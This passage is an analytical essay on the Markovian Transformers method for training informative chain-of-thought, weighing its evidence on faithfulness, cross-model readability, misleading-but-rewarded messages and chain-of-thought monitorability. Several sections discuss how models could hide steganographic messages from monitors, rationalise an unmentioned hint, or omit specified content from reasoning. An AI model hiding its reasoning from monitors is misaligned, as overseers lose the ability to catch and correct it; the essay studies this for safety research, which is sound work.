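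Neither property depends on how the model arrived at the text. Jia and colleagues test models on arithmetic problems that come with a hint, such as a guess from a Stanford professor. A Markovian model that trusted a wrong hint would have to pass the professor's number through its chain of thought, but it could do so by writing a calculation that ends in that number, without mentioning the professor. The reader would then give the wrong answer, and a person checking the text would see a calculation error but not where it came from.

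Viteri and colleagues acknowledge that the model could work out an answer while reading the question and then write a justification for it. They argue that the KL penalty and the length limit make this unlikely in practice, but they don't claim that the text fully reflects the model's computation. Neither safeguard does much to prevent a short, conventional justification, since it fits within the limit and looks like something the frozen copy might have written.

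## Do the experiments show that informative messages are interpretable and honest?

The experiments show that a model can learn to write notes and then answer questions from them. *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling* reports that after training, Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 57.1% of GSM8K's school math problems from its chain of thought alone, up from 19.6%. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice school science questions, accuracy rose from 36.1% to 79.9%.

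To measure how hiding the question affects accuracy, the team also trained a non-Markovian variant, which can still see the question when it answers. On average, the Markovian models scored within about 3 to 4 percentage points of this variant. So the bottleneck reduces accuracy only slightly on these tasks, but it isn't the source of the improvement, because training with the question in view improves accuracy slightly more.

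Some of the improvement may also have little to do with reasoning. In an earlier version of *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, the team trained another open model, Mistral 7B, to write for a frozen copy of itself, and its GSM8K accuracy rose from 24.64% to 35.71%. On sums of fifteen numbers, Mistral's text contained the right total up to 90% of the time, but the frozen reader gave each token of the answer a probability of only about 50%. The team attributed this gap to the reader's uncertainty about what sort of text should follow the word "Answer:". The published method trains the reader too, so its score could rise just because it learns the format.

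### Does the answer depend on the text?

The perturbation test damages a chain of thought and measures how much less likely the right answer becomes:

drop = ln π(ans | CoT) − ln π(ans | damaged CoT)

Suppose the damage lowers the right answer's probability from 0.80 to 0.10, a drop in log-probability of ln 8, or about 2.08 nats. For a reader that can still see the question, the probability might fall only to 0.60, a drop of 0.29 nats. Viteri's team found that Markovian models had systematically larger drops than matched non-Markovian ones, across different types and amounts of damage.

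The design makes this result likely, because only the non-Markovian reader can go back to the question when the notes are damaged. The test confirms that the answer depends on the text, but it doesn't show which parts matter.

The earlier experiments with Mistral provide a little evidence. The team changed 30% of the digits, corrupted 30% of the characters, or cut off the last 10% of the text. Near the start of training, when the reader could barely predict the answer anyway, the damage slightly improved its predictions. Later the damage made them worse, and cutting off the last 10% began to do so fairly early. The team suggests that the reader relied especially on the final tokens, which are the most likely to contain the answer.

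If so, the reader may be copying the total and ignoring the steps. The team says that a chain of thought should ideally contain every necessary step and be "maximally fragile", so that changing the meaning of any step changes the answer. A list of running totals may not meet this standard. If someone changes 83 to 38 early on and leaves 761 at the end, a reader that copies the last number will still answer 761. Changing one intermediate step at a time would test this more directly than random damage does.

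Even a perfectly fragile text could misdescribe how the model reached its answer, as with the professor's hint. Viteri's team cites a similar finding by Miles Turpin and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that the order of multiple-choice options can influence a model's answer without being mentioned in the model's justification. Damaging such a justification would lower the answer's probability just as damaging real reasoning would, so the perturbation test can't distinguish them.

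The paper's wording on this became more cautious. Early figures labeled the damage experiments as tests of "faithfulness", meaning how well the stated reasoning reflects the real computation. A later version says the team focuses on informativeness "rather than aiming for faithfulness", which better describes what the experiments measure.

### Can another reader understand it?

In the cross-model test, a model that took no part in the training reads the trained model's chain of thought and predicts the answer. If the trained model had developed a private code, the outside model's predictions shouldn't improve along with the trained model's. In the earlier version, Llama 2 7B read Mistral's texts, and the two models' log-probabilities for the right answer rose together during training. The published paper also reports that its chains of thought generalize across architectures. The Hoover Institution's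 announcement of the paper makes the stronger claim that they "transfer better across models".

This is good evidence against a code that only one model can read, and it is the best support for the team's claim that the KL penalty and gradient descent discourage steganographic encoding. But the arithmetic version of the test is easy to pass. The right total appears in up to 90% of the texts, so any competent model can copy it, and the writer doesn't need a code. The test also scores only the answer, so it would miss a hidden message sent alongside it. Finding out whether the KL penalty helped would require a comparison with a model trained without it.

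A text can also be readable to many models and still be hard for people. An appendix to an early version summarizes the paper in compressed strings such as "thtfctrsprdthrghintmd". Claude 3, a model from Anthropic, restored most of the meaning, though it expanded "MT" to "Motivate-Then-Predict" instead of "Markovian training". Strong models might pass such text to one another without difficulty, although the KL penalty discourages it.

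Viteri and colleagues have not reported a test with human readers. They took Llama's success with Mistral's texts as evidence that people would understand the texts, and left training for human readers to future work. They suggested using several models as readers so that the writer couldn't adapt to the quirks of one, using a weaker model as the reader, or asking the reader to imitate the intended audience.

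A commenter on *Superhuman Articulacy as an LLM Safety Target*, a 2026 forum post about how badly language models explain their work, argues that weak models used as readers are poor stand-ins for people who lack context, because they misunderstand things in different ways than people do. A person who knows the subject well may be lost only because a term was never defined, while a weak model may guess what the term means and then fail at the arithmetic.

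One of the team's logged examples does look easy for people to use. Late in training, Mistral added fifteen numbers step by step and got 814 instead of 824. A reader who checks the steps can see that it wrote 609 + 95 = 694 instead of 704 and carried the error to the end. A researcher could test whether people can use the trained text by showing it to them without the question, asking them for the answer, and seeing whether they can find mistakes planted in the steps.

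### From "truthful" to "informative"

The first version of the paper, in 2024, defined a sender's "truthfulness" as how much it helps the receiver predict. Later titles use "informative" instead. The team doesn't seem to have explained the change, but an appendix to a later version of *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling* suggests a reason. According to the appendix, truthfulness "requires some internal information", whereas anyone can measure informativeness from a model's inputs and outputs. Telling a lie from a mistake requires knowing what the speaker believed, which the reward doesn't measure.

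The appendix also explains why the team still thought informativeness might help with truth. Tests such as TruthfulQA work only as long as people can tell which popular beliefs are wrong. But programs that play the board game Go kept improving after they passed the best human players, because a computer can always work out who won. The team hoped that prediction could provide a similar measure, since a person's success at predicting the next camera frames can be used to grade a model's messages even if the model already predicts those frames better than the person.

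The appendix then applies this to the ELK diamond. It lists honest reporting and human simulation as two ways a trained classifier might generalize, and says that the team's approach "favors the second", human simulation. This may be a slip, since the surrounding text presents the method as progress on the problem. But the statement agrees with ARC's conclusion that the human simulator's answers are more useful for predicting future video.

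### Informative messages that are false or misleading

A sender that always states the opposite of the truth can be very informative. Suppose rain and dry weather are equally likely, and a forecaster always says the opposite of what it expects. A receiver that has learned this habit hears "dry" and gives rain a probability of 0.95. If it rains, the message has improved the receiver's prediction by log₂(0.95/0.5), or about 0.93 bits. An honest forecaster of the same skill would improve it by the same amount. But a newcomer who takes "dry" literally might give rain a probability of 0.05, and the message would then make that reader's prediction worse by about 3.3 bits.

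Informativeness therefore depends on both the sender and the receiver, and a high score doesn't show that the words have their usual meanings. The best reply is that developers can choose a receiver whose understanding of the words is already fixed. A frozen model that learned English from ordinary text will take "dry" to mean dry, so the contrary forecaster will lose points until it changes its habit. Human readers would have the same effect. The team's earlier experiments used such a receiver, since they trained only the writer. The published method no longer has a fixed receiver, because it trains the reader along with the writer.

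Freezing the receiver doesn't guarantee that messages are accurate. In one example from early in training, the correct sum was 1020, but Mistral wrote several times that it was 2314. The receiver still gave the correct answer's tokens a higher average log-probability after this message than after the baseline text (−4.30 compared with −8.32), so the false message earned a reward of about 4 nats. The message included "Answer: 2314", which probably helped by showing the receiver that a number should follow "Answer:". The late text with the wrong total of 814 also beat its baseline, by 1.09 nats. False messages can earn a reward because it depends only on how much better the receiver predicts the answer after the message than after the baseline text.

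These were honest mistakes, as far as anyone can tell, and better training reduces them. Selective truths are harder to deal with, because the receiver can understand every word and still form a false belief. Suppose a company ran five trials of a drug, and two found a benefit. The receiver has to predict the company's press release, which praises the drug. A receiver that heard only about the two successes might give this praise a probability of 0.9, while one that heard about all five trials might give it 0.6. The misleading message then scores about 0.58 bits higher than the full account.

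If the receiver had to predict an independent review of the five trials instead, the full account would probably score best. A model that learns to predict slanted documents can be rewarded for passing on the slant, so the choice of text matters at least as much as the choice of receiver.

Viteri and colleagues acknowledge that a more knowledgeable model might use its knowledge to deceive people. They answer that better foresight may also produce better values, if values are opinions about how to act so that the whole group gains foresight. Viteri made a similar argument in 2022 about selection for communication. The experiments don't test this claim, because they involve only one model, with no group and nobody it could gain from deceiving.

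### Being able to explain and being willing to report

*Superhuman Articulacy as an LLM Safety Target* usefully separates articulacy from truthfulness. Articulacy is the ability to communicate precisely and readably. Truthfulness is the disposition to report accurately what one has seen, to look for more information when needed, and not to misreport for the sake of some other goal. A model can have either without the other, so a clear report may still be false.

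Viteri's method seems well suited to teaching models to write clearly. The post says that models invent jargon and write as if the reader had followed every step of their work, possibly because the models that grade them in training see the entire context. A commenter wondered whether a judge that saw only a random fragment would produce clearer writing. The reader in Viteri's method is in a similar position because it no longer has the question, only the message, so a writer that leaves out something the reader needs will get a lower reward.

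The method has a weaker effect on truthfulness, since it rewards accuracy only about things that help to predict the answer. It still does more for truthfulness than grading for clarity does. Another commenter on the post points out that a model can clearly explain an unwelcome truth or a welcome falsehood, and a rubric for good writing doesn't distinguish between them. Viteri's reward compares the message with the text that actually follows, so a falsehood gets no reward for being what the reader would like to hear. This protection fails when that text itself reflects what people like to believe.

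Training a model to communicate well could also make its dishonesty easier to detect. The post argues that if a model is known to be an excellent communicator, a misleading report is less likely to be the result of poor wording, and so is stronger evidence that something is wrong with the model's intentions. This would be a benefit even if training for informativeness did not directly make the model more honest.

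### Models that no longer need to write things down

Readable reasoning matters for safety because developers use it to monitor models. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called it a unique but fragile opportunity to look for signs that a model intends to misbehave. They recommended that developers consider how their decisions affect how well reasoning can be monitored. Training with a bottleneck is one such decision, and it is meant to make reasoning more readable.

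By late 2026, however, models were generally becoming harder to monitor. The UK government's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind that article, add that some are weakening faster than they had expected. Models can now solve much harder math problems without writing out any steps. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did this with problems that would take a strong competition student more than half an hour, while earlier models managed only problems that would take a few minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they still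 struggle to do so over very long texts.

This weakens one of the team's arguments. In the earlier version, the team said that bare answers weren't a concern in its experiment, because Mistral could hardly add fifteen numbers without written steps. A more capable model may not need the steps, and then nothing in the reward would make it write them. Harder problems would make written steps necessary again, but only until models could solve those problems without them too.

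A bottleneck might still help with long tasks. A model may reason a lot silently within one step, but if it can carry only a short text to the next step, its plans and discoveries have to pass through words that people can read. A monitor would then have a single place to look. Viteri's 2022 comments describe this setup as an Observation–State–Action loop. The experiments so far use single questions and passages, so they don't show whether a model would write its plans openly over many steps.

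The accuracy loss of 3 to 4 points comes from an 8-billion-parameter model on short tasks, and it could be larger on tasks that depend on earlier details whose importance only becomes clear later. A stricter length limit on the notes would leave less room for irrelevant or hidden content, but it would also push the model toward the kind of shorthand that Claude 3 could read but most people can't. Training is also slower, because Viteri's method has to write each message one token at a time before scoring it, while ordinary next-token prediction processes all the tokens of a text in parallel. The team wrote that the method would need to greatly improve interpretability or predictive accuracy to justify the slower training in general language modeling.
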